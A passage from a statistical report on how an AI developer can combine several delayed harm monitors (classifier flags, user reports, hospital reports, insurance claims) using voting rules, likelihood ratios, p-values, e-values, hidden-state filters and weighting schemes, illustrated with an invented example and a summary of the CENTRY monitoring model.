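| D: insurance claims | none | none | none | none |

B and C have received about twice the normal number of reports, but A has received only about a third more than normal. How the company should combine these results depends on the form they take. A monitor might supply an on/off alarm, an estimate of the harm rate, or a measure of the evidence for a hypothesis, such as that the update has doubled the harm.

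Estimates are the easiest to combine here because no two monitors catch the same harm. The company expected 25.3 reports at the normal rate of 1 harm per million conversations and received 39, so its combined estimate is 39 ÷ 25.3 = 1.5 harms per million, with a 95% range of 1.1 to 2.1. That range narrowly excludes the normal rate and narrowly includes the doubled rate of 2.

Adding the counts assumes that the update multiplied the harm by the same factor everywhere, but the separate estimates are 1.4 for A and 2.0 for both B and C. Medical reviewers often face this problem, because a treatment can work better in one study than in another. They can use a random-effects model, which treats the true effects as draws from a bell-shaped distribution. *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses* (Deeks, Higgins and colleagues, 2026) recommends prediction intervals to show how much the effects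 vary. With only three monitors, however, the company could hardly estimate that variation.

### Voting on alarms

A regulator sometimes receives only alarms, without the counts behind them. For example, a hospital group and a developer may each report only whether they have seen a problem. The regulator then needs a voting rule to combine the alarms.

Suppose there are *n* independent monitors, each with probability *f* of a false alarm when nothing has changed and probability *q* of missing a real increase.

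| Rule | Probability of a false alarm | Probability of a miss |
|---|---|---|
| Any monitor | 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ | *q*ⁿ |
| All monitors | *f*ⁿ | 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ |
| At least *k* of *n* | sum of C(*n*, *j*) *f*ʲ (1 − *f*)ⁿ⁻ʲ for *j* from *k* to *n* | sum of C(*n*, *j*) (1 − *q*)ʲ *q*ⁿ⁻ʲ for *j* from 0 to *k* − 1 |

C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* monitors out of *n*. If the monitors have different error rates, the same logic applies, but the company has to multiply the individual probabilities.

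Suppose each monitor in the example raises an alarm at the lowest count that would occur less than 5% of the time at the normal rate. That is 26 reports for A, 9 for B and 7 for C. The last two rows of the next table use the total number of reports instead of the separate alarms.

| Rule | False alarms | Missed doublings | Alarm on day 60? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 3.8% | 4.2% | No |
| B alone | 4.5% | 43% | Yes |
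| C alone | 3.4% | 61% | No |
| Any of the three | 11.2% | 1.1% | Yes |
| At least two | 0.4% | 28% | No |
| All three | 0.006% | 78% | No |
| Total of 35 or more | 3.9% | 0.9% | Yes |
| Total of 40 or more | 0.4% | 5.5% | No, one short |

Adding up the monitors' reports works better than voting. A threshold of 35 total reports gives about a third as many false alarms as the "any" rule and slightly fewer misses. A threshold of 40 has the same false alarm rate as "at least two" but misses a fifth as many doublings. Voting does worse because it treats A's 24 reports, two short of its threshold, the same as 10. McKenzie and Brennan (2019), in *Synthesizing and presenting findings using other methods*, call vote counting based on statistical significance "unacceptable" in medical reviews.

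The "any" rule is common in disease surveillance, where health departments run a separate control chart for each data stream. *An Algorithm for Early Outbreak Detection in Multiple Data Streams* (Dassanayake and French, 2019) notes that this makes it easy to see which stream caused an alarm but produces more false alarms. With 20 independent streams and a 5% false alarm rate for each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. The usual remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted false alarm rate by the number of streams, but the paper warns that it can be very conservative. In the example, the correction would raise B's threshold from 9 reports to 11, and no monitor would have raised an alarm on day 60.

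Delay also limits how early a voting rule can raise an alarm. A rule that requires all four monitors to agree could not raise one before day 91, when D gets its first day of coverage. A rule that requires at least two could not raise one before day 15, because until then only A has a complete period. A voting rule should therefore count only the monitors that have data, and should not treat the lack of an alarm from the others as a vote for safety.

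If the company has only the monitors' alarms, acting when any monitor raises one suits a minor response that is easy to undo, such as pausing a release for a day. Requiring alarms from at least two monitors suits a more disruptive response. Requiring alarms from all of them is hard to justify when the monitors are slow and receive few reports, because that rule misses most real problems.

### Weighing the evidence for a doubled rate

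With counts, the company can calculate how strongly they support one hypothesis over another. If a monitor expects *m* reports at the normal rate, and harms occur independently of each other, the Poisson distribution gives the probability of exactly *x* reports as

e⁻ᵐ *m*ˣ / *x*!

If the update has doubled the rate, the monitor expects 2*m* reports and the probability is

e⁻²ᵐ (2*m*)ˣ / *x*!

Dividing the second expression by the first gives the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable the observed reports are if harm has doubled than if it has not. Most of the terms cancel, leaving

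2ˣ × e⁻ᵐ.

Each report received doubles the ratio, and each report expected divides it by e, or about 2.7. The two effects balance, giving a ratio of 1, when a monitor receives 1.44 times its expected number of reports. A received 1.36 times its expected number, just below that level, and its ratio is about 0.35. B and C are above that level, with ratios of about 5.1 and 3.2.

If the monitors are independent, the company can multiply their ratios to get 5.7. This means the reports are 5.7 times as probable if the update has doubled the harm as they are if it has changed nothing. Putting the totals, 39 reports received and 25.3 expected, into the formula gives the same answer.

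The probability that harm has doubled also depends on how plausible a doubling was beforehand. Suppose one in ten of the company's past updates doubled this kind of harm. The prior odds are then 1 to 9, and multiplying them by 5.7 gives odds of 0.63 to 1, or a probability of 39%. With the same reports, the probability would be 5% if only one update in a hundred had doubled the harm, and 71% if three in ten had. The company should therefore write down its prior before it sees the reports, when it has less reason to adjust the figure.

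The ratio compares only the two hypotheses in the formula, "normal" and "doubled", but a 50% increase in harm fits these reports better than either. The reports are about 24 times more probable if harm has risen by 50% than if it has not risen. To avoid missing such an increase, a company could spread its prior probability over increases of several sizes and calculate a ratio for each.

The formula also treats every report as separate evidence. If one faulty answer circulates online and five people complain about it, their complaints multiply the ratio by 32.

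### When the fastest monitor disagrees

The classifier (A) has the shortest delay and the most data, but using it alone on day 60 would have lowered the company's probability of doubled harm from 10% to 4%. Adding B raises the probability to 16%, and adding C raises it to 39%.

If harm had doubled, A would receive 24 or fewer reports only about 3% of the time, so chance is a poor explanation for its low count. A smaller increase would explain the counts more easily. If harm had risen by 50%, the company would expect about 27 reports from A, 7 from B and 4 or 5 from C, and none of the actual counts would be surprising.

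Alternatively, the update may have changed the wording of harmful answers so that the classifier catches fewer of them. If the rate of harm had doubled, there would have been 118 harms in A's complete period, and A's 24 reports would mean that its capture rate had fallen from 30% to 20%. The error could also be in B and C, if publicity has led more people to report.

The monitors also cover different periods. C's reports cover only the first 15 days after the release, while A's cover 59. If the update doubled the harm at first and users then learned to distrust certain answers, C would show a doubling and A a smaller average increase. The company can check this by counting A's reports for the first 15 days alone. A count of about 9, twice the normal number, would support this explanation.

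It matters which explanation is right because a single faulty monitor can dominate the product. Suppose harm has doubled but the classifier's capture rate has halved. A would then receive about 18 reports, roughly its normal number, and its ratio would be 0.005. The product for all three monitors would be 0.09, which favours the normal rate by 11 to 1, even though B and C still show a doubling. A has this much influence because its expected number of reports is the highest and the formula treats its capture rate as known exactly.

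### Combining p-values

The monitors will not always supply counts that fit the same formula. One team might compare complaints with last year's, while another compares users of the new version with users of the old one. Statisticians can still combine the results if each team reports a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if nothing has changed. In the example, the p-values are 8.9% for A, 4.5% for B and 8.4% for C. None is very small, but getting all three would be unusual if nothing had changed.

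Ronald Fisher's method, from 1932, multiplies the p-values and calculates −2 times the natural logarithm of the product. If the *K* p-values are independent and nothing has changed, the result follows a chi-squared distribution with 2*K* degrees of freedom (Vovk and Wang, 2019, *E-values*). In the example, the result is 16.0 with 6 degrees of freedom, which gives a combined p-value of 1.4%.

Stouffer's method converts each p-value into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, adds these numbers and divides the sum by the square root of *K*. The three p-values convert to 1.35, 1.69 and 1.38, so the combined value is 4.42 ÷ √3 = 2.55, which corresponds to a p-value of 0.5%. Stouffer's method responds more strongly than Fisher's when several p-values are moderately small, as they are here, and less strongly when one is very small.

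Both methods require independence. If the company cannot assume it, it can use the Bonferroni correction and multiply the smallest p-value by three, which gives 13.5%. It can also double the average of the p-values, which gives 14.5%. *Testing with p∗-values* (2020) notes that twice the average is a valid p-value, while the average itself is not always one. Both results are about ten times larger than the combined p-value from Fisher's method.

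### Combining e-values

An *e-value* is a non-negative measure of evidence whose average is at most 1 when there is no excess harm. Vovk and Wang explain it as the result of a bet. Someone stakes one dollar against the claim that there is no excess harm, at odds that give no expected profit if the claim is true, and the e-value is the number of dollars they end up with. Ending up with 20 dollars or more would be good evidence against the claim, because the chance of that is at most 1 in 20 if the claim is true.

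The likelihood ratios in the example are e-values. When *x* has a Poisson distribution with mean *m*, the average of 2ˣ is eᵐ, so the average of 2ˣ × e⁻ᵐ is 1. This holds only if the company's expected count is correct. If A's true normal count were 10% higher than the company believed, the average would be 5.9 instead of 1, and A would tend to produce evidence of harm even when the update was harmless.

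E-values are easy to combine even when the monitors may depend on each other. Vovk and Wang show that the average of several e-values is an e-value, whatever the dependence between them. This is because the expected value of a sum equals the sum of the expected values, even for dependent quantities. *How e-values generalize hypothesis testing* (2024) proves the same for weighted averages, so the company could give more weight to the monitors it trusts more, as long as it chose the weights before seeing the results.

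Multiplication needs a stronger condition. It is valid if the e-values are independent, or under the weaker, sequential condition that each e-value still averages at most 1 whatever the earlier ones turned out to be. If the company mistakenly entered C's reports twice, as if they came from two monitors, the two e-values would be identical. With 3 reports expected, their product would average e³, or about 20, when nothing had changed.

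Averaging all four monitors gives (0.35 + 5.1 + 3.2 + 1) ÷ 4 = 2.4, compared with 5.7 for the product. D has no data, so it counts as 1, the neutral value. Vovk and Wang quote a scale by the statistician Harold Jeffreys on which values between about 3.2 and 10 are substantial evidence, while values between 1 and 3.2 are hardly worth mentioning. On that scale, the combined evidence is substantial if the monitors are assumed to be independent and hardly worth mentioning otherwise.

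The company could also leave out D and average the other three monitors, which gives 2.9. This is legitimate because the company knew from D's delay, before seeing any reports, that D would have nothing on day 60. Leaving out A because its value is low would not be legitimate.

Vovk and Wang prove that little improvement on averaging is possible. If a rule treats all e-values alike and remains valid under any dependence, any result it gives above 1 is no higher than the average. *Merging sequential e-values via martingales* (2020) points out that p-values, by contrast, are easy to combine when independent and difficult when not. Averaging also limits the effect of a faulty monitor. If the classifier's capture rate had halved and its e-value were 0.005, the average would fall only from 2.4 to 2.3, while the product would fall from 5.7 to 0.09.

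The drawback of e-values is that they give weaker evidence when everything works. A combined e-value of 5.7 corresponds to a p-value of at most 1 ÷ 5.7, or 18%, compared with 1.4% from Fisher's method on the same reports. The gap can be smaller with more data. In a simulation by Vovk and Wang with a weak but real effect, the product of e-values gave weaker evidence than Fisher's method for the first 2,000 observations and similar evidence after that.

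The sequential condition is useful because evidence about a release arrives in stages. *Optimizing Social Utility in Sequential Experiments* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) uses it in a proposed procedure for approving drugs. After each trial, the regulator calculates an e-value from the number of successes and multiplies it by the e-values from earlier trials. The regulator approves the drug once the product reaches 1/κ, where κ is the highest acceptable probability of approving an ineffective drug. The probability of approving an ineffective drug stays at or below κ however many trials there are.

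A company could do the same with harm by calculating an e-value each week from the days that have just become complete. It has to use each report only once. If it calculated an e-value of 5.7 from all the data available on day 60, recalculated from all the data available on day 67 and multiplied the two, it would count the first 60 days' evidence twice.

### When the harm rate changes

Every calculation so far assumes a constant harm rate since the release. But the rate can rise as users find new uses for the product, or fall when the company fixes a fault. A hidden-state model treats the harm rate as an unknown that changes gradually from day to day, and estimates each day's rate using the reports about that day.

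The calculation alternates between two steps. The prediction step carries yesterday's estimate over to today and makes it less certain, because the rate may have changed overnight. The update step corrects the estimate using new reports. The best-known version is the Kalman filter, which engineers use to track aircraft and guide robots. For a single quantity that is as likely to drift up as down, the prediction step adds the variance of one day's drift to the variance of the estimate. The update step adds the precision (1 divided by the variance) of the new reports to the precision of the estimate.

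A report about a harm 45 days ago does not directly measure today's rate. Engineers have the same problem when a camera image reaches a navigation system after newer readings from other sensors, and they call it an out-of-sequence measurement. The most direct solution, which *To Compute or not to Compute?* (2022) sets out for networks of sensors, has three steps:

1. Return to the estimate for the time that the late measurement concerns.
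2. Update that estimate with the late measurement.
3. Repeat the later predictions and updates in order, up to the present.

This requires storing past estimates and measurements. *Recursive Distributed Collaborative Aided Inertial Navigation* (2024) describes keeping them in a buffer that covers a fixed length of time. The company's buffer would have to go back more than 90 days, or D's claims would arrive with no estimate to correct.

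Late reports still give some information about today's harm rate, but less if the rate drifts quickly. Suppose the rate typically drifts by 5% a day, and treat C's six reports as if they all concerned day 15. Estimating the logarithm of that day's rate from six reports gives a variance of about 1/6, or 0.17. Carrying the estimate forward to day 60 adds 45 × 0.05² = 0.11, for a total of 0.28. About 3.6 fresh reports would give the same variance. If the rate drifted by 10% a day, C's six reports would be equivalent to only 1.6 fresh ones. The company should still keep the old reports, because their age doesn't make them less informative about how much harm the update did in its first two weeks.

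Much of the engineering literature is about avoiding the third step, because there is little time to recalculate while a vehicle is moving. *Self-Tuning State Estimation for Adaptive Truss Structures* (2020) combines fast strain gauges with a slower camera to estimate how a structure is moving. Its algorithm replaces all gauge readings taken since the camera image with one equivalent reading, so the filter can go back and correct its current estimate in one step. *Continuous-discrete multiple target tracking with out-of-sequence measurements* (2021) first estimates where the tracked objects were at the time of the late measurement, then updates their paths.

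Particle filters, which represent the unknown state by many random samples, need more computing to handle late measurements. According to *Efficient delay-tolerant particle filtering* (2010), running such a filter backwards can take as much computing as rerunning it from the time of the late measurement. A company with four daily counts doesn't need shortcuts like running a filter backwards. It can recalculate the whole history every night, which is simpler and easier to check.

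It may still help to know how far back in the reports to look. *On the Forgetting of Particle Filters* (Karjalainen, Lee and colleagues, 2023) proves that, under certain conditions, a particle filter quickly forgets its starting point, in a number of steps that grows only with the logarithm of the number of samples. One condition is that the hidden state can move fairly freely between all its possible values. A lasting defect in a model would not meet that condition, so old reports could remain informative for as long as the version is in use.

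Harm monitoring also differs from tracking in two ways that the model has to account for. First, an incomplete count of harm reports can be mistaken for a low one, whereas a late camera image is plainly missing until it arrives. The model therefore has to scale each day's expected reports by the share that should have arrived by now, as in a nowcast. Second, a release can change the harm rate suddenly. A model that allows only gradual drift would spread a sudden doubling over many days, so the company's model has to allow a jump on the release date. In a staged release, it also needs a separate rate for each version.

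### CENTRY, a hidden-state model for AI

*CENTRY* (Banerjee and Raju, 2026) proposes a hidden-state model for monitoring deployed AI systems. The model uses a system's inputs and outputs, without access to its internal workings, to estimate four hidden quantities: a fast-changing one that represents the current interaction, and three slow-changing ones that represent the risk from the system's data, hardware and model.

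CENTRY predicts each interaction, then measures how surprising the actual one is, as minus the logarithm of the probability it had assigned. It then revises its estimates of the hidden quantities and converts the three slow ones into risk ratings between 0 and 1. If a rating exceeds its limit, CENTRY changes the system's configuration, for example by blocking a data source or switching to a safer model. It also adjusts its own parameters after each interaction.

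Banerjee and Raju illustrate this with a medical assistant. A clinician asks about using two medicines together, and the assistant replies that no special review is needed. CENTRY had assigned a 4% probability to a confident answer without sources, so the surprise is 3.2, above the threshold of 2.5. The risk rating for data is 0.977, above its limit of 0.3, while the ratings for hardware and model stay below 0.04. CENTRY therefore disables a source of doubtful origin and requires two approved sources to agree before the assistant can give a confident answer. It predicts that the data rating will fall to 0.02.

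Banerjee and Raju chose all these numbers, including the effect of the intervention, so the example shows how the calculation works but not whether it would work in practice. They prove 28 theorems about properties such as false alarms and how quickly risk comes back under control, but the important ones depend on conditions that a developer would have to verify, such as accurate probabilities and effective interventions. They report no experiments, but they propose damaging one component at a time to test whether the matching rating rises while the others stay stable.

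CENTRY does little to handle delayed reports. It assumes that every interaction is visible immediately, and while running it uses only those interactions and its own past interventions. Incident reports and known outcomes can enter a separate training database that links past interactions to likely causes, so a hospital report that arrives after 45 days could improve how CENTRY interprets future conversations. But CENTRY does not revise its estimate for the day of the harm and update later estimates to match, as a tracking system would.

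One of the theorems concerns "detection delay", the number of cycles between a lasting rise in risk and the rating reaching its limit. This does not include the time a user takes to complain. The theorem also assumes that the filter has information about the change in the system's behaviour from the moment it happens, whereas a harm monitor has to detect that change.

To include the four monitors, a developer would have to add an equation for each that links the hidden risk on a given day to the reports that arrive later. CENTRY's structure would allow this. The developer would also need to convert the ratings to harms per million conversations, because one cannot tell from a data rating of 0.977 whether harm has doubled.

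### Choosing a rule and showing the separate results

The simplest rule that fits the data is usually the best choice, because each additional assumption could be wrong. For most companies with counts and a single recent release, that means adding the counts or multiplying the likelihood ratios, then checking how much the result changes if the monitors are not independent.

| What the monitors supply | Condition | Suitable rule |
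|---|---|---|
| Alarms only | Response is cheap and reversible | Any monitor |
| Alarms only | Response is costly | At least *k* of the monitors that have data |
| Counts and expected counts | Independent, with no harm counted twice | Add the counts or multiply the likelihood ratios |
| P-values from different tests | Independent | Fisher or Stouffer |
| P-values from different tests | Dependence unknown | Bonferroni, or twice the average |
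| E-values | Dependence unknown | Average |
| E-values from successive periods | Each valid given the earlier ones | Multiply |
| Reports with dates of harm | Harm rate may be changing | Hidden-state model with late updates |

Whichever rule it uses, the company should show the separate results beside the combined one. McKenzie and Brennan require this in medical reviews, where a table and a chart of the individual results should accompany any synthesis. In the example, the combined ratio of 5.7 comes from two monitors that suggest a doubling and one that does not, so somebody should check the classifier now. If it had come from three monitors with ratios of about 1.8 each, the sensible response might have been to wait for more data.

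It also helps to repeat the calculation, leaving out one monitor each time. Deeks and colleagues recommend such sensitivity analyses to find out whether a conclusion depends on a few influential decisions. The conclusion here depends on which monitors are included. The probability of doubled harm is 39% with all three, 65% without A, 11% without B and 16% without C. B's nine user reports affect the result more than one would expect from so few, so an error in B's capture rate would change it a lot.

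Each result should appear with the period it covers, since a reader might otherwise think C's six reports are about the past week. For D, the company should show the date of D's first coverage, day 91, instead of a zero, which would look like good news.

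## Setting the weights

On day 60 the company in the invented example added up the reports from its three active monitors, which implicitly weighted each monitor by its share of the reports expected at the normal rate. The classifier (A) accounts for 17.7 of the 25.3 expected reports, so it gets 70% of the weight. User reports (B) get 18% and hospital reports (C) get 12%. If the company had weighted the three estimated harm rates equally, its combined estimate would have been 1.8 harms per million conversations instead of 1.5.

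People may want to give a monitor more weight because it is reliable, because its information is current, or because it covers severe harms. A single "importance" score doesn't show which of these reasons applies. A company might score C highly because hospital reports are accurate and concern serious injuries, and then forget that on day 60 they cover only the first 15 days of the release.

### Severity and the weight of evidence

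Severity should affect the estimated loss from a harm, not the weight given to reports of it. A report of a death is no more likely than a report of a wasted afternoon to be true, or to describe something the AI system caused. Suppose there is a 5% probability that an update causes a harm costing $10 million, and a 60% probability that it causes a different harm costing $100,000. The expected losses are $500,000 and $60,000, so the company should deal with the severe harm first, although the evidence for it is weaker. If the company also multiplied the odds of that harm by ten because it is severe, the 5% would become 34%. This would count severity twice and mislead anyone who later read the 34% as a probability.

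*The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, 2026) proposes escalating findings by weighted severity instead of by the number of incidents. The weights depend on the user's situation, such as how well the user can judge what an AI system is and how much damage the user's decisions can do. One serious incident would reach regulators when many mild ones would not.

Weighting reports by severity is a sensible way to decide what to investigate first. One credible report that a chatbot encouraged a suicide justifies an investigation, which is a small burden compared with another death. But the weighted total is a poor measure of whether harm has increased. Suppose a company normally receives 50 mild reports a month and one report of a death every two months, and counts each death as 100 mild reports. Its monthly score averages 100 with a standard deviation of 71, almost all of which comes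 from random variation in the number of deaths. A 40% rise in mild reports would add 20 points and go unnoticed. If the company counted mild reports separately, the same rise would be almost three standard deviations above the average.

Williams and Scurrell also want regulators to add up low-severity signals so that they notice accumulating harm before a catastrophe. A single severity-weighted score would make that harder. The company can meet both aims by counting mild and severe harms separately and acting on weaker evidence when the harm is severe.

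Severe harms sometimes leave better records. A death produces a certificate and perhaps an inquest, so the company may know the capture rate for deaths more accurately than for bad advice. The quality of these records, rather than the severity of the harm, is a good reason to give a monitor of deaths more weight. Even good records may not establish the cause, and Williams and Scurrell list the difficulty of separating AI's effects from other influences as a limitation of their framework.

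### Weights for independent monitors

Suppose two monitors give unbiased, independent estimates of the same harm rate, with variances *v*₁ and *v*₂. If the company gives the first a weight of *w* and the second 1 − *w*, the variance of the combined estimate is

*w*²*v*₁ + (1 − *w*)²*v*₂.

Setting the derivative to zero gives the weight with the smallest variance:

*w* = *v*₂ / (*v*₁ + *v*₂).

This makes each monitor's weight proportional to 1 divided by its variance, for any number of independent monitors. If two monitors have variances of 1 and 4, their weights are 0.8 and 0.2, and the combined variance is 0.8, slightly lower than the first monitor's alone.

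The 70% for A comes from these weights. If a monitor would receive *m* reports on average at the normal rate, and the true rate is *r* times normal, its estimate has variance *r*/*m*. Since *r* is the same for every monitor, the weights are proportional to *m*, and the weighted average equals the total number of reports received divided by the total expected.

If the company estimates each count's variance from the count itself, low counts will appear more precise than high ones and get too much weight. Lista (2016) describes this problem in physics in *Combination of measurements and the BLUE method*. If two identical monitors received 4 and 9 reports, the correct average would be 6.5, but this method gives 5.5. A monitor that happened to receive no reports would have an estimated variance of zero and get all the weight. These errors make releases look safer than they are. Lista's remedy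 is to recalculate the variances from the combined estimate and repeat until the estimate stops changing. For simple counts, this gives the same result as adding them up.

Errors in a monitor's assumed capture rate add to the error from chance. If the company's figure for A's capture rate is typically off by 30% of its value, A's estimate of the harm rate will be off by about 30% too, however many conversations A scans. A count of 11 reports has about the same relative error from chance alone, so A should never get more weight than a monitor with 11 reports and an exactly known capture rate. On day 60, allowing for this error would cut A's weight from 0.70 to 0.41 and raise the combined estimate from 1.5 to 1.7.

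### Correlated monitors and negative weights

If the two monitors tend to make the same errors, the variance of the combined estimate has an extra term, 2*w*(1 − *w*)*ρσ*₁*σ*₂, where *σ*₁ and *σ*₂ are the standard deviations and *ρ* is the correlation between the errors, which the next section explains how to measure. Minimising the variance again gives

*w* = (*σ*₂² − *ρσ*₁*σ*₂) / (*σ*₁² + *σ*₂² − 2*ρσ*₁*σ*₂).

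For variances of 1 and 4, the results are:

| Correlation | Weight of the better monitor | Weight of the worse monitor | Combined variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.8 | 1.33 | −0.33 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 2.00 | −1.00 | 0 |

The worse monitor's weight turns negative when the correlation exceeds the smaller standard deviation divided by the larger, here 0.5. The weight is negative because the difference between the monitors' estimates contains information about the error they share, not because the worse monitor is wrong in a way one could simply reverse. With a correlation of 1, the worse monitor always errs in the same direction as the better one and by twice as much. If the better monitor estimates 2.0 harms per million and the worse 2.6, the shared error must have added 0.6 to the better estimate, so the true rate is 1.4. With a correlation of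 0.8 the inference is weaker, and the combined estimate is 1.8. Both results are lower than either monitor's estimate. *Too similar to combine?* (Radchenko, Vasnev and Wang, 2023) offers the natural explanation that when a weight is negative, both estimates are probably too high or both too low.

The company has to estimate the correlation, and its estimate may be far off. If it has compared the two monitors on ten past releases and found a correlation of 0.5, the 95% range is about −0.2 to 0.9. The best weight for the better monitor could then be anywhere from about 0.8 to 1.5. If the company assumes a correlation of 0.8 but the monitors are independent, the combined variance is 2.2 instead of the expected 0.8, which is worse than using the better monitor alone.

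Assuming the highest possible correlation "to be safe" can be worse still. In the table, a correlation of 1 gives a variance of zero, which would make the company certain of its answer. Valassi and Chierici (2013) show in *Information and treatment of unknown correlations in the combination of measurements* that whenever a weight is negative, increasing a correlation further makes the result look more precise. The cautious assumption here is a correlation of 0.5, where the calculated variance is highest and the worse monitor gets no weight.

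Forecasters usually replace negative weights with zero. Radchenko and colleagues found that this often helps because it makes the weights more stable, but that zero is an arbitrary cut-off. In the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters, choosing the cut-off from the data improved on equal weights by up to 20% for economic growth and more than 20% for unemployment. A company with a few past releases has too little data to tune a cut-off, so it should probably use zero.

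### When equal weights do as well

John Bates and Clive Granger introduced these weights to forecasting in 1969 in *The Combination of Forecasts*. They combined two sets of airline passenger forecasts, using each set's past errors to set its weight, and found that the combination could have a smaller mean squared error than either set alone. They suggested five ways of estimating the weights, three of which ignore correlations.

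Later researchers kept finding that a simple average was hard to beat. *Combining forecasts* (Clemen, 1989) reviewed two decades of studies. In a competition covering 1,001 economic time series, the simple average did better than the other combination tested. In two other studies, weights that ignored correlations did better than weights that used them. *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022) reports similar results up to the M4 competition, in which an equal-weight combination came third for yearly data. Economists call this the forecast combination puzzle, because the best weights should in theory do better than equal ones.

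*A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (Smith and Wallis, 2009) attributes the puzzle to errors in estimating the weights. *The forecast combination puzzle* (Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues) works out how much these errors increase the variance of the combined estimate. If the errors are unrelated to the estimates being combined, the increase is the variance of the weight multiplied by the variance of the difference between the two estimates. Suppose two independent monitors have variances of 1 and 2. The best weights give a combined variance of 0.67, and equal weights give 0.75. A typical error of 0.17 in the weight is enough to cancel the advantage of the best weights, and the company could expect an error of about that size if it estimated the variances from seven or eight past releases.

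The finding has exceptions. In *Combining predictive distributions for time-to-event outcomes in meteorology* (2025), equal weights did worse than most alternatives at predicting the first hard freeze of the season. A method that learned its weights from features of the data came second in the M4 competition, but it had 100,000 series to learn from. *The Simulacrum* (2026) reports that a neural network trained to combine forecasts beat an equal average of two other networks in only about 49–59% of cases, depending on the dataset.

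The company can weight harm monitors by their expected counts without a record of past errors, because it can calculate those counts from exposure and capture rates. If it knows these exactly, equal weights would raise the variance of its day 60 estimate by about 70%. The case for unequal weights weakens as the capture rates become less certain. If each capture rate is typically off by 50%, the inverse-variance weights are much closer to equal, at 0.43 for A, 0.31 for B and 0.26 for C. Equal weights are reasonable when the company has no good evidence about which monitor is more accurate.

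Combining estimates also does not remove persistent errors. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) re-examines Bates and Granger's example of forecasts for 1953 and finds a correlation of about 54% between the combined forecast's errors in successive months. Subtracting half of the previous month's error would have improved the next forecast. If a company's combined estimates have been too low for several releases, it should suspect that it has overestimated a capture rate.

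### Discounting old evidence

When the harm rate may be drifting, the company also has to reduce the weight of older reports. The simplest way is to give the evidence a half-life:

weight = *m* × 0.5^(*a*/*h*),

where *m* is the weight it would have if it were new, *a* is its age in days and *h* is the half-life. With a half-life of 30 days, evidence that is 30 days old counts half as much as new evidence, and evidence that is 90 days old counts an eighth as much.

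This formula reduces all evidence of the same age by the same proportion. A better version adds the variance from drift, as the hidden-state model does:

weight = 1 / (*v* + *a* × *s*²),

where *v* is the variance of the estimate (of the logarithm of the harm rate) and *s* is the typical daily drift. Suppose a slow monitor's estimate is 90 days old and has a variance of 0.02, while a fast monitor's is new and has a variance of 0.10. If the harm rate is stable, the slow monitor deserves five times as much weight as the fast one. If the rate drifts by 5% a day, the fast monitor deserves more than twice as much as the slow one. They deserve equal weight when the rate drifts by about 3% a day.

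A slow monitor should therefore sometimes get the largest weight when the harm is stable, as it might be if an updated system gives the same wrong answer to the same medical question every day. In the invented example, insurance claims (D) are 90 days late but have the highest capture rate. If the harm rate stays constant, D should get the largest weight from day 358 if the company knows every capture rate exactly, or from day 136 if A's capture rate is uncertain by 30%. A half-life of 30 days would discard at least seven eighths of D's evidence for no benefit.

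A classifier that was accurate last year may also be less accurate now because users or models write differently. Several of Bates and Granger's methods use only a monitor's recent errors, or give older ones less weight. Wang and colleagues warn that such weights vary more and can perform poorly if nothing has changed. If the weight on an error halves every three releases, a record of 30 releases provides about as much information as nine equally weighted releases. Discounting older errors is therefore worthwhile only if the company has a reason to expect change, such as a new classifier or reporting form.

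### Setting weights when confirmed harms are few

Most of these methods require a record of how accurate each monitor has been, and a new product may not have one. For the classifier, A, planting harmful conversations can partly replace that record, if the company labels them so it can exclude them from the harm counts. If A catches 30 of 100 planted conversations, the 95% range for its capture rate is 21% to 40%, and the typical error is about 15% of the value. Reducing that error to 5% would take about 930 planted conversations. Planting is harder for slower monitors. Testers can submit complaints to check that B's form works, but this doesn't show how many injured users would fill it in, and hospital injuries can't be planted at all.

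For such monitors, the company may have to ask experts. Roger Cooke developed a way to weight experts by testing them. Each expert answers questions whose answers the organisers already know, usually by giving a median and a range that should contain the truth 90% of the time. Cooke's method scores how well the stated probabilities match the answers and how narrow the ranges are, then multiplies the two scores to get a weight. Experts whose probabilities match too poorly get a weight of zero. The organisers then use the weights to combine the experts' answers to questions they cannot answer themselves, such as what share of people harmed by bad medical advice would complain.

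Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross Validation for the Classical Model of Structured Expert Judgment*, tested the method on 33 studies. They set weights using some of the questions with known answers and checked them on the rest. Performance weights beat equal weights on the combined score in 26 studies. The gain came from narrower ranges, but the weighted experts' probabilities matched the held-out answers somewhat less well than the equal average did. A company that mainly wants to avoid overconfidence might therefore prefer the equal average. To use performance weights, it would need test questions similar enough to its real ones, perhaps about reporting rates for drugs or consumer products, because there are few established answers about AI harms.

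Late outcomes eventually provide a better test. Wang and colleagues describe a method, proposed by Bunn in 1975, that suits small samples. It weights each forecast by the probability that it will be the most accurate next time, starting from prior judgement and updating as results come in. The company might begin by crediting A, B and C with two imaginary wins each, so that one lucky result changes the weights only a little. If A then came closest to the confirmed harm rate for two releases and C for one, the weights would be 4/9, 2/9 and 3/9.

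This learning is slow, however. If the company releases an update every 30 days and relies on D's claims to confirm the harm rate, it will have no confirmed results for its last three releases when it launches the next. It also has to check cases beyond those that one monitor found. If investigators look only at conversations that A flagged, they will never find a harm that A missed, and A will look better than it is.

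### An index that mixes different kinds of incident

Weights can reduce the error in several estimates of the same quantity, but they do much less for sources that measure different things. A recent index of AI incidents illustrates this. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report on insurance for AI agents, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) wanted an equivalent of road deaths per mile driven, so they built an index of incidents and an index of use for 2023 to 2025 and divided the first by the second.

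The incident index is an equal average of four series, each measured relative to its own 2023 value where that exists:

| Series | What it counts |
|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Publicly reported incidents, mostly from the news |
| OpenAI disclosures | Notices about illegal content, moderation actions and reports to a child protection centre |
| Anthropic disclosures | Banned accounts and reports to the same centre |
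| Lawsuits | Cases filed that involve generative AI, 173 in all |

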